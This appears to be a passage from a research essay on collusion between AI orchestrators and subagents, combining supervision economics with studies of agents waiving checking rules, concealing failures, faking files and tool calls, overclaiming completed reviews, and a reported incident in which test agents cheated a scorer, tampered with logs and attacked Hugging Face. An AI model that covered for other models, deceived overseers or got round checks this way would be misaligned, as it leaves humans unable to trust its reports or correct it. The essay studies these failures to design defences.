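δ ≥ *R* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*R*)

In the earlier example *p* was 0.3, so the subagent would need a weight of about 0.93. The deal also fails if both sides know which round is the last. The subagent won't repay in that round, so the orchestrator won't keep quiet in it. The subagent then loses nothing by defaulting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

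Wiping memory between tasks removes this support. An orchestrator that remembers nothing can't tell which subagents repaid it, so it can't punish default. If the subagent's instance (one running copy of a model, with its own context) ends with the task, no later round can benefit it. In both cases δ is effectively 0, so the largest credible repayment is 0 and the orchestrator does better to take even a small reward for the log. The wipe has to cover shared files and notes too, because they could also hold a record of who repaid whom.

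*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of models that waived a checking rule for each other. Wiping both models' memories stopped this in every case, but it often continued when partial memory remained. The paired models were equals, with no supervisor. They often kept waiving the rule after the reward had stopped, so their memories seem to have preserved a habit as well as any expectation of gain.

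Su treats an agent's patience, meaning the weight it puts on the future, as something designers choose. In Su's account, patience depends less on the AI model's parameters than on the software around it. Lasting memory, a stable account, a record of past performance and credible promises of future resources all raise it, and a reset sets it to zero. Su's formal model has one principal and one agent, and its purpose is to get honest work from the agent. A patient agent works hard even when the principal checks only some of its output, because it could lose later bonuses by shirking. Better checking reduces the patience needed. Su's derivation simplifies by assuming that shirking always ends the relationship, although an agent that shirks sometimes succeeds anyway. Su examined the effect of continuity in a simulation, so the result does not measure how patient real models are.

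If Su is right, continuity has a drawback that a two-party model can't capture. A human who keeps the same subagents and lets them remember past work may get better results, but also creates the prospect of future dealings that side deals depend on. This matters more as products move towards agents that keep their identity and history across tasks. Su cites several assistants, including OpenClaw and Manus, as examples of this move.

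The human can keep some of the benefit by preserving each subagent's record but changing its orchestrator, much as Tirole's organizations rotate their managers. If a subagent is assigned at random among ten orchestrators that share no notes, each orchestrator works with it in about one round out of ten. Then *p* is at most 0.1 for any pair, and a repayment of 80 requires a weight of nearly 0.98.

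### Copies that choose alike

Two copies of one model might not need promises to collude if each could count on the other to reach the same decision. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models match each other's choices without communicating. People are fairly good at this. Two strangers trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100 because these stand out. Game theorists call such options focal points.

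The researchers used 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The researchers told the models either to pick an option, to guess a partner's choice, or to coordinate with a partner. More than 20 models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The score is the probability that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

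| Amsterdam questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Told to coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

When told to coordinate, models within these two families agreed slightly more than people did. Agreement fell when Aharon and colleagues pooled several families, and people clearly outperformed the pooled models on the Nottingham questions.

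I think the row for picking matters more for side deals than the row for coordinating.

People's answers rarely matched until they were asked to match them, whereas most of the models' agreement was there from the start. The models' agreement seems to come more from shared tendencies than from reasoning about the partner. Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is useless if the partner sees a different order. Some of the shared tendencies would surprise a human overseer. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

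In all these questions, both players want to match. A side deal is harder, because the subagent does best if the orchestrator keeps quiet and the subagent then repays nothing. Similarity can help only if the subagent treats its own decision as evidence of what the orchestrator, its copy, will do. Suppose the subagent believes with probability *q* that the orchestrator decides as it does. It then expects 100*q* − 80 if it resolves to repay 80 and 100(1 − *q*) if it resolves not to, so repaying is better only when *q* is above 0.9. For comparison, a score of 2.24 on a question with five options would mean that two answers match 45 percent of the time, though a choice between silence and disclosure could be easier to predict.

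This reasoning also stops working once the subagent knows what the orchestrator did. If the log is already missing from the final report, defaulting on the deal can't restore it. Many decision theorists would say the subagent should never reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the orchestrator's.

Anthropic's experiments show how similarity between agents can help or hurt a side deal. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a pricing game, agents that had no direct channel used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other and both lose if both do it, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at once, even though they could talk. Similarly, copies that are inclined to disclose a side deal will all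 disclose it.

When two similar models are both inclined to keep quiet, they don't need to find, negotiate or police a deal. Their similarity raises *k* without changing the stake. This support fails when the two have different information, as an orchestrator and its subagent nearly always do. The orchestrator has the human's request and everybody's reports, while the subagent has a brief. Using different model families for the two roles would weaken the support further.

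### A goal that both models share

If the orchestrator and the subagent both favour the outcome of staying silent, neither has to offer the other anything in return. Their shared goal might be to keep a project running or to protect another model from replacement. Anthropic lists protecting another model among the goals that models have pursued against a user's instructions.

Let *g* be the value of silence to the orchestrator itself, in the same units as the reward. The human then has to offer at least *g* even if the subagent gives nothing, and

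*r* ≥ *k* · *D* + *g*

if the subagent also pays. When *g* is larger than any reward the human can offer, no reward deters the orchestrator, and cutting the subagent's stake to zero makes no difference. The human has to get the information some other way. Rewards in training work differently, because they can change what a model pursues instead of competing with it. But the trainer has to be able to tell honest reports from dishonest ones.

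A model could also come to treat the other model's gains as its own. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a blog post about an incident in which OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the company Hugging Face, cites research on what language models identify with. A model can identify with the single running instance, its weights, a persona or the whole model family, and a conversation on an unrelated topic can change which of these it identifies with. An orchestrator that identified fully with its weights, and shared those weights with the subagent, would count the subagent's 100 credits as its own. It would disclose the log only for a reward of at least 100, as it would if *k* were 1 and the deal were binding.

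The post suggests that a swarm identity may have spread among the agents through their message board. A commenter offers a simpler explanation, that each agent helped others in the hope of getting help in return. The author replies that the published fragments give some support to both views, which seems fair. The difference matters for prevention because resetting memory removes the expectation of returned favours and any identity picked up from a conversation, but not an identity that came from training.

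Shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal, however. Anthropic had three instances of the same model each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon treated each other as saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. Some runs ended in a truce, including nearly all of those with the model Mythos 5. Still, the assigned task shaped the agents' initial behaviour much more than their shared weights did. A human who gives the orchestrator and the subagent different tasks may therefore already have made shared weights less likely to hold a side deal together.

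### Subagents that learn to take direction

Finally, obedience could hold a side deal together even if the models share no goal and don't expect to work together again. When developers train models to work as subagents, they reward them for accepting an orchestrator's instructions. A model that has learned this well may also accept an instruction to leave something out of its report.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes such training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson argues that strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely. Strange Loop Canon's essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* similarly speculates that models have become so good at following instructions that they rarely step outside the job they were given.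 A subagent like that might not object to an omission if objecting wasn't part of its brief.

The evidence for this is weak so far. OpenAI's view is a developer's explanation of one incident, and Anderson cites no experiment that compares models with and without subagent training. The agents deferred to peers on a message board, not to an orchestrator. They were probably looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the group may only have given them an excuse. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and was using models with reduced refusals. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents coordinated without permission in a separate incident, and that it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. A direct test would have an orchestrator ask two versions of one model, only one of them trained as a subagent, to omit something the human had requested.

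If deference does work like this, the subagent gives up almost nothing by going along, so *k* could be far above 1. The subagent's stake may be zero, because the orchestrator may be the one with something to hide, such as a plan that wasted half the budget. A reward for disclosure would then have to exceed what the orchestrator gains by hiding its mistake, and the size of that gain can't be inferred from the subagent's stake.

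Deference fails when the subagent has an instruction that it ranks above the orchestrator's. The human can try to supply one by putting a request for honest reporting directly into every subagent's context. Without it, a subagent told to leave out the costs may assume that the human doesn't want them, in which case only the orchestrator has misled the human. Deference also tends to leave evidence, because the orchestrator usually has to ask for the omission in the brief, where anyone who reads it can see the request.

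### Reasons a deal may never form

Most current models show little sign of a lasting interest in reward. Su's experiment gives this some support, since describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded across 240 runs (*p* = 0.62). An orchestrator's promise of better treatment next time is also just an incentive described in a prompt. But a model that is already doing its best can't respond to a promise by succeeding more often, so we can't infer from this result whether a promise could make a model less honest.

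Even without any such interest, training can still make silence more common, and the trainer then enforces the deal by accident. This works best when both favours fall within one episode, because training usually credits a model only for what happens in the episode being scored, so it would not reinforce repayment in a later one.

A subagent with honesty training may refuse to collude. In Cahyono's study, newcomers refused when they replaced one member of a colluding pair after the reward had stopped. The 11 agents that hid their own failures are a reason not to rely on such refusals, although lying to cover one's own failure is different from lying for an orchestrator.

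Refusal is most useful when a deal needs several subagents to keep quiet. If each of five subagents has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five go along only about a third of the time. But if they are copies that always make the same decision, they all go along 80 percent of the time.

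## What experiments and incidents show about AI models covering for one another

*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) showed that two language models that both begin by enforcing a rule can start waiving it for each other within a few rounds. Cahyono's work on colluding pairs builds on that experiment. Together, the two studies show how models start to cover for one another and what makes them stop.

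### Two agents and a rule that only a rejection satisfies

In the experiment described in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training remedy, two agents go through ten episodes together. In each episode, each agent does a separate task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received a complete log of the other's tool calls. These logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

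After the verdicts, each agent learns whether it judged correctly. It earns 10 points if its own verdict matched the facts and another 10 if the other agent's verdict did. It then writes a private note to keep for later episodes. If the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*, an agent judging without the log earns an average of 10*p* points from its own verdict by accepting and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting. In the model that Luo and colleagues ran, *p* was about 0.87, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3.

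Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, this happened at least once in 93.6 percent of trajectories (complete runs of ten episodes). Luo and colleagues rescored the published runs for ten of the task sequences and found that joint acceptance ranged from 14 percent of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, was 82 percent. Choosing a more capable model therefore doesn't protect against collusion, and in this game it may make collusion more likely, because *p* rises with capability and so does the gain from accepting.

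Sometimes the agents openly agree in their messages to relax the rule. In one of Cahyono's runs, a Gemini agent pointed out that full logs would not fit and proposed that both accept if the conclusions seemed reasonable. More often, one agent relaxes the rule privately. After feedback has marked several of its correct rejections as wrong, an agent might write in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accept in the next episode.

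Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note of this kind before their first acceptance without the log. Agents that were still rejecting went on to accept in 63.8 percent of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 97.2 percent and zero. Open agreements were rarer in Cahyono's sample, where they started 9 of 45 collusions. None of the collusions between copies of GPT-6-Luna started that way.

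Neither route depends on a promise between the agents, because each agent earns more points by accepting, even if the other always rejects. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the supervisor gives up a reward by keeping quiet and wants something in return. The agents do have a reason to persuade each other to accept, since each earns 20 points if both accept correct work and nothing if both reject.

The experiment also lacks two of the three tiers, a separate supervisor and a human principal. Each agent is both a worker and a checker, and a rule and a points formula take the place of the human.

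### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

Cahyono (October 2026) asked what keeps a pair colluding once it has started. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite checked code under the same rule, with two rounds of messages instead of five. Cahyono saved each pair's history at its second joint acceptance, which gave him 45 histories, 15 per model. He then resumed each history several times with one thing changed, to compare each pair with itself. The study had 1,325 runs.

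The table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted after the change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
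| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private notes deleted, reward stops | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for past verdicts deleted, reward stops | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| All memory deleted, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never accepted jointly in ten episodes, so the reward starts the collusion. But two of the three models kept colluding almost as before after the rewards stopped, even with a notice in every episode that they had.

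More surprisingly, most agents kept accepting work without the log when they saw the penalty only as a lower score. Suppose, for illustration, that the other agent's work is correct 87 percent of the time, as in the runs of Luo and colleagues. With a penalty of 10 points for every acceptance without the log, accepting earns 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3, so an agent that compared the two would reject. An audit message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a modest one on the others.

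Tirole's condition for a collusion-proof reward, *r* ≥ *k* · *D*, assumes that the supervisor makes this sort of comparison. These agents mostly didn't, at least in the four episodes Cahyono gave them. A human who wants to pay for disclosure may therefore have to do so before a habit forms and say plainly what the payment is for.

After the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance, but only because the new agent always rejected. The remaining GPT-6-Luna agents still accepted in 73 percent of their verdicts, the DeepSeek agents in 99 percent and the Gemini agents in 56 percent. Cahyono also told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner, but this made no difference.

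When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were new. For Gemini, it had formed again in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. Two new DeepSeek agents collude so quickly that keeping one colluder could not speed up the process. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model family, and how fast it returned depended mostly on how readily the newcomer's model accepts.

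Cahyono's results weaken the case for rotating orchestrators among subagents. Rotation breaks a deal that depends on repayment by a particular partner. In Cahyono's pairs, the habit didn't depend on the partner, so it continued after the partner changed, and the reward then led the new partner to join in.

The effect of deleting only part of the memory differed between models and also depended on how the collusion began. After Cahyono deleted the Gemini pairs' past messages, pairs that had started with an open agreement still accepted jointly in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for pairs that had started privately. The open agreements had probably left traces elsewhere, such as in the reasons the agents gave for their verdicts.

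In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only the last five episodes gradually stopped accepting as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory kept accepting jointly in 72 percent of episodes. In this model, memories of past rewards, rather than the unrewarded episodes in between, seem to sustain the habit.

Finally, Cahyono made it possible to follow the rule. He told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, about as rarely as agents without any memory did. This shows that the agents could still read evidence and reject bad work. However, they no longer had an incentive to accept it, because an agent with a complete log can both obey the rule and earn the points.

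These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono kept only pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Persistence also varied with the type of task. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases, the notice that rewards had stopped cut joint acceptance to 1 episode in 25, compared with 56 percent on code.

### Adaptation or collusion

Cahyono partly agrees with the objection that the agents simply adapted to a bad rule. Nobody could send the required log, most of the work was correct, and the feedback kept marking obedient agents wrong. A sensible human colleague might also have started to accept summaries. He considers it reasonable that the behaviour began, but sees a problem in that it continued after the reward ended and with a new partner.

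I would grant less. The agents could always obey the rule by rejecting, and their instructions were to maximize reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Both also knew that the log hadn't arrived. They therefore had the relevant information and departed from their instructions, which is the test for collusion used here. The agents often mentioned the missing log in their reasons, but someone who saw only the word "accept" would be misled.

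The adaptation also let bad work through. In the untrained model that Luo and colleagues ran, agents accepted 72.5 percent of the work they judged, and 10.5 percent of all verdicts were acceptances of incorrect work. So about 14 percent of the accepted work was wrong, compared with 13 percent of all the work. On these figures, the summaries didn't help the agents tell good work from bad, although the sample is only 200 verdicts from one model.

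The best support for the adaptation reading comes from smaller tests that Cahyono ran on ten GPT-6-Luna histories. In one, an auditor asked each agent whether the other had sent its complete log, and warned that the other agent would lose 10 points if the honest answer was "no". The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in these episodes without the log, but they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In another test, an agent admitted that its work might be wrong, mentioned that it had accepted the other agent's work last time, and asked for the same in return. The other agent accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

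These tests are closer to a side deal than the main experiment is, since they measure whether an agent will shield its partner from a superior or repay a favour. GPT-6-Luna almost never did either. It seems to have learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence without becoming loyal to its partner.

But the tests gave the models little reason to cheat. In the auditor's test, the partner had 10 points at stake and no way to reward the auditor for staying silent, so in Tirole's terms *D* was 10 and *k* was 0. In the favour test, accurate verdicts still earned the points, so both agents would have lost points if they had accepted work that was wrong. We still don't know what these models would do for a favour worth having.

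### A private channel between teammates

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for collusion inside larger teams. The agents share out tasks such as software tickets, meeting times or hospital patient transfers. They discuss their plans over several rounds, then each makes the choices assigned to it. A formula gives each agent a reward based on the combined result, and the team should maximize the sum of these rewards.

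To measure whether a coalition gained, Nakamura and colleagues compute each agent's regret. This is the highest reward the agent could have obtained by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same, minus the reward it actually got:

regret of agent *i* = max *r*ᵢ(any choice by *i*, others unchanged) − *r*ᵢ(actual result)

The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If the two members each have a regret of 1 and the four other agents each have 3, the advantage is 2. A positive advantage doesn't prove that the team lost anything, so the researchers also compare the team's total reward with the best total available. A separate language model rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

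In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions received a private channel in addition to the public one. Their advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but the rating of their messages rose by a point or more in only 2. When the researchers also told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude without being told to, but 11 models out of 19 is weak evidence for that. Any increase counts, however small, and if the channel made no difference, 11 or more models would still show an increase about one time in three. The effect of the instruction is much more convincing, because the chance of 15 or more is about 1 percent. The one private message they print from the uninstructed pairs is also innocent. In it, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests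 one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. The researchers concede that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra opportunity to talk.

A suspicious message is a poor guide to whether collusion took place. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but didn't carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. Across the 19 models, the message ratings and the coalition's advantage had a weak negative correlation, −0.24 without the instruction to collude and −0.14 with it. If an orchestrator's brief asks a subagent to leave something out, someone has to compare the final report with the trace to see whether the subagent complied.

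One result from the hospital task is especially relevant to orchestrators. An agent called the provisioner controls resources that all departments need. When the researchers told coalitions to pursue their own interests, those that included the provisioner succeeded much more reliably than those made up of department agents. Some coalitions were also told to keep the overall result intact so that nobody would notice. Those that included the provisioner did well for themselves while the hospitals' total result stayed close to that of an honest team, so a human who judged the team by its results would have seen nothing wrong.

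An orchestrator has similar control over budgets, so this is some reason to watch it more closely than its subagents. But the provisioner is only partly like a supervisor, because it hands out resources but doesn't score the other agents or report on them, and no human depends on what it says.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents cooperated without permission on a much larger scale. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it intends to isolate its agents from one another in most training and evaluation, but these agents had found a way to share a message board.

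OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

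The agents' main aim was to pass the evaluation. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an investigation he helped carry out, says that within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI traced the incident to several patterns of misbehaviour, including cheating for reward, unauthorized communication and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. The last pattern resembles the situation in Shi and colleagues' game, where the agents also faced a demand they couldn't meet honestly.

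None of these accounts mentions an agent whose job was to judge another's work and report on it to a human. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its samples, so its research does include orchestrators and subagents. But Greenblatt places the 1,200 agents on the board in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. That arrangement fits peers, not a supervisor and its subagents.

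The supervisor in this case was software, consisting of the scorer and the logs between the agents and OpenAI's researchers. The agents tried to fool it. In Tirole's model, the agent instead wins the supervisor over, which couldn't happen here because the scorer had no interests of its own. The incident is therefore strong evidence that many models can work together against a check, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a model acting as the check would join in.

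A human can guard against vertical collusion by rewarding the orchestrator for hard information, such as proof that a task was easy. This only works if neither the orchestrator nor its subagents can tamper with the logs to fake or destroy that proof. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clearly faked tool calls.

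It is uncertain how far the incident carries over to systems in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's own assessment. The outside investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's web version of the report gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July.

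### Deception by one party alone

Collusion is probably not the most likely cause when an orchestrator gives a human a misleading report. Models mislead users fairly often without colluding with another model.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* found such behaviour in all 11 agents it tested, and how often it occurred depended on the obstacle. The benchmark has 200 tasks of five types, and a judging model checked whether each agent disclosed what had gone wrong. The table shows how often the agents concealed it.

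| Obstacle | Average (percent) | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5 | 27.5 to 97.5 |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4 | 55.0 to 90.0 |
| The file is unreadable and the agent silently uses a similar one | 53.6 | 2.5 to 90.0 |
| No download tool is available | 72.1 | 30.0 to 97.5 |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7 | 0 to 82.5 |

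In the last case, agents created a fake file without admitting it in 45 percent of runs. GPT-5 never did, and its developer had trained it specifically against deception.

The wording of the task had a large effect. In three of the models, concealment fell from 90 to 57.5 percent on average when the researchers stopped requiring a fixed answer format. An explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess cut it from about 75 to 35 percent. An orchestrator's brief to a subagent usually prescribes an output format and may not include an instruction to report problems. An ordinary brief could therefore cause a subagent to hide a failure, even if neither the orchestrator nor the subagent sought an advantage.

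These tasks were impossible by design, but Smyth and colleagues used feasible ones. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a code repository or a set of mathematical proofs, and counted a file as opened if the model had seen even one distinctive line of it. Even by this standard, the model missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the model claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. The researchers' prompts didn't pressure the models to lie, and the researchers asked them to say how they had scoped the review.

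The same researchers ran the experiment that comes closest to three tiers. Six models did the reviews in 1,200 runs. They had to use subagents in half the runs and work alone in the other half. With subagents, the models opened more of the files and reported 69.6 percent of the planted defects, up from 49.9 percent. But the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading more often, 93.8 percent of the time compared with 80.7 percent.

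The second comparison can give the wrong impression because delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Based on the percentages, about 276 of the 600 solo reviews misled the user, compared with about 183 of the 600 delegated ones, so a user would have been misled less often with subagents. The incomplete reviews in the two groups may also differ in ways that affect honesty, since delegation had removed many of the easier cases.

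This experiment had a user, a lead model and subagents, but the lead model had no power to reward the subagents. Smyth and colleagues also pooled the files opened by both tiers and judged only the final report. A misleading report could therefore mean that a subagent concealed a gap from the lead model, that the lead model left out a subagent's honest admission, or that both withheld something they knew. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. That would be the first case, which is not collusion. The researchers also recorded the subagents' sessions, so someone could check what each subagent told the lead model in the misleading runs, which seems to me the easiest next step.

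### The missing three-tier experiment

None of these studies combines a human who relies on a report, an orchestrator that rewards its subagents, and a subagent that can give something in return. Without all three, an experiment can show that models break rules together or mislead a user, but not that one model rewarded another for staying silent.

Such an experiment could use the running example. A person, or a script standing in for one, would ask both models in advance to report how hard the task was. The subagent would receive a hard task's budget for an easy task, and the surrounding software would put a log proving this into the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator would score the subagent and decide whether to use it again. The subagent would assess the orchestrator's planning, and the human would see that assessment.

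This version should be compared with a second one in which neither side has anything to offer, because the orchestrator's score has no consequences and nobody asks the subagent about the planning. If the orchestrator left out the log equally often in both versions, it would be acting alone or out of a habit that it shares with the subagent. If it left out the log more often in the first version, that would point to an exchange. If the rates were 45 percent in the first version and 30 percent in the second, about 160 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference, far fewer than Smyth and colleagues needed for their delegation experiment.

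A third version could replace the subagent with a script that always reports that the task was easy. If the orchestrator still told the human that the task was hard, it would be deceiving them without the subagent's help.

The experimenters could also vary how much the human pays for the log. If the subagent stood to lose 100 credits and the orchestrator began to disclose at a reward of 40, then *k* would be about 0.4, or less if the orchestrator also valued silence for its own sake. Cahyono's penalty results suggest there may be no such threshold, because a model with an established habit can keep to it when it no longer benefits from it. The experiment would then need to test each reward level on models with no memory of the previous levels.

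## Paying the supervisor to report honestly

So far the human has countered side deals by offering the orchestrator a reward of at least *k* · *D* for the log that proves the task was easy. The human could also give the orchestrator a share in the final result, penalize it for hiding evidence, or reduce what the subagent stands to lose. Each design requires the human to observe something, and some create new ways to cheat.

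### Rewards for bad news

A reward for the log works only if the human receives the log itself. If the human pays 80 credits for a bare statement that the task was easy, the orchestrator earns the most by making that statement every time, and subagents with hard tasks lose the 100 credits they need. This reward also makes the orchestrator's threats of false accusation believable, because it would profit from carrying them out. Without the reward, it would gain nothing from a false accusation, so a subagent could ignore the threat.

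Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010) analyse this trade-off in *Bribery versus extortion* and find that the fear of inducing extortion may make it best for the principal to tolerate bribery, but that the principal should never allow extortion. Extortion is worse because it hurts careful subagents. Suppose a subagent that skips its checks has to pay the orchestrator 70 credits to keep quiet, while a careful subagent pays nothing. The bribe then works like a 70-credit fine for careless work. If the orchestrator also extracts 70 credits from careful subagents by threatening a false report, a subagent no longer saves anything by being careful.

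Hard evidence removes this threat, because the orchestrator can't forge proof that a hard task was easy. *Bribery vs. extortion*, a 2008 version of the paper, assumes only that the supervisor and agent must work together to forge information, and supervision is still valuable under that weaker assumption. A log gives more protection if it is kept where the orchestrator and subagent can't tamper with it, even together.

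Even with genuine evidence, the orchestrator can earn a reward for reporting a problem it caused. It sets the budgets, so it could request a hard task's budget for a task it knows is easy, then collect 80 credits for proving that the budget was too large. It could also put most of a solution in the folder before the subagent starts. The human can limit this by rewarding only evidence about things the orchestrator didn't control, such as files that existed before the job began. That requires timestamps that neither model can change.

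### Good evidence held back

Even when nobody can forge evidence, the orchestrator can threaten to hide evidence that would help the subagent. Mookherjee's observation that supervisor and agent both want the principal to see favourable evidence doesn't account for this threat. Vafaï models it in *The Design of Institutions*. The agent chooses whether to work, and the supervisor finds hard proof of that choice with probability *p*.

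Suppose working costs the agent 10 credits and *p* is 0.5. With an honest supervisor, the principal can pay 20 credits for proof that the agent worked and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects 10 credits from working, which just covers its effort. But a dishonest supervisor who finds this proof can demand up to 20 credits for passing it on, and an agent that expects this has no reason to work.

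Vafaï's remedy is to pay the agent 20 credits both when the supervisor proves that it worked and when the supervisor reports nothing. Only proof of neglect then lowers the agent's pay, so the supervisor can't threaten to lower it by hiding proof of work. The principal pays 20 credits every time instead of half the time, which doubles the expected cost. In general, the expected cost rises from *c*, the cost of the agent's effort, to *c*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the supervisor finds proof. The remedy is therefore most expensive where this chance is low.

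A neglectful agent still has 20 credits to lose and would bribe the supervisor to hide the proof. By the same reasoning as before, the principal therefore has to promise the supervisor at least *k* · 20 for proof of neglect. In Vafaï's model this promise costs nothing, because the agent works and the principal never has to pay. In the running example, easy tasks turn up whatever the subagent does, so the human keeps paying for proof of them. Rewarding proof that a subagent was careless could therefore cost much less than rewarding proof that its task was easy.

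Vafaï finds that tolerating the threats costs the principal less when most supervisors are honest. If 80 percent are honest, the principal can pay 25 credits for proof of work and nothing otherwise. The agent still expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 25 = 10 credits, and the principal's expected cost is 12.5 credits instead of 20. Tolerance is the better policy whenever the share of honest supervisors exceeds *p*. Khalil and colleagues conclude instead that extortion is never worth allowing. The results probably differ because Vafaï's supervisors cannot forge evidence and are often honest.

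Vafaï also assumes that a dishonest supervisor carries out its threat when the agent refuses to pay, although it gains nothing by doing so. If the supervisor were given a small reward for reporting any hard evidence, good or bad, it would lose that reward by carrying out the threat. An orchestrator that won't meet the subagent again would then do better to hand over the evidence.

Flatter pay can also reduce the stake in collusion. If the human narrows the gap between the budgets for hard and easy tasks from 100 to 40 credits, the reward needed at *k* = 0.8 falls from 80 to 32. The human has to count everything the subagent gains from a favourable report, including scores and reselection, because any gain left out can still fund a bribe. As in Tirole's model, flatter pay weakens the subagent's incentives and tightens the budgets for hard tasks.

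### A share in the result

Suppose the human gives the orchestrator a share *s* of any credits it saves. Disclosing the log then brings the orchestrator *s* · *D*, and silence brings it at most *k* · *D*, so it discloses if *s* is at least *k*. The human doesn't need to know the size of the stake, because the payment grows with it. A fixed reward can be too small if the human underestimates what the subagent has to lose.

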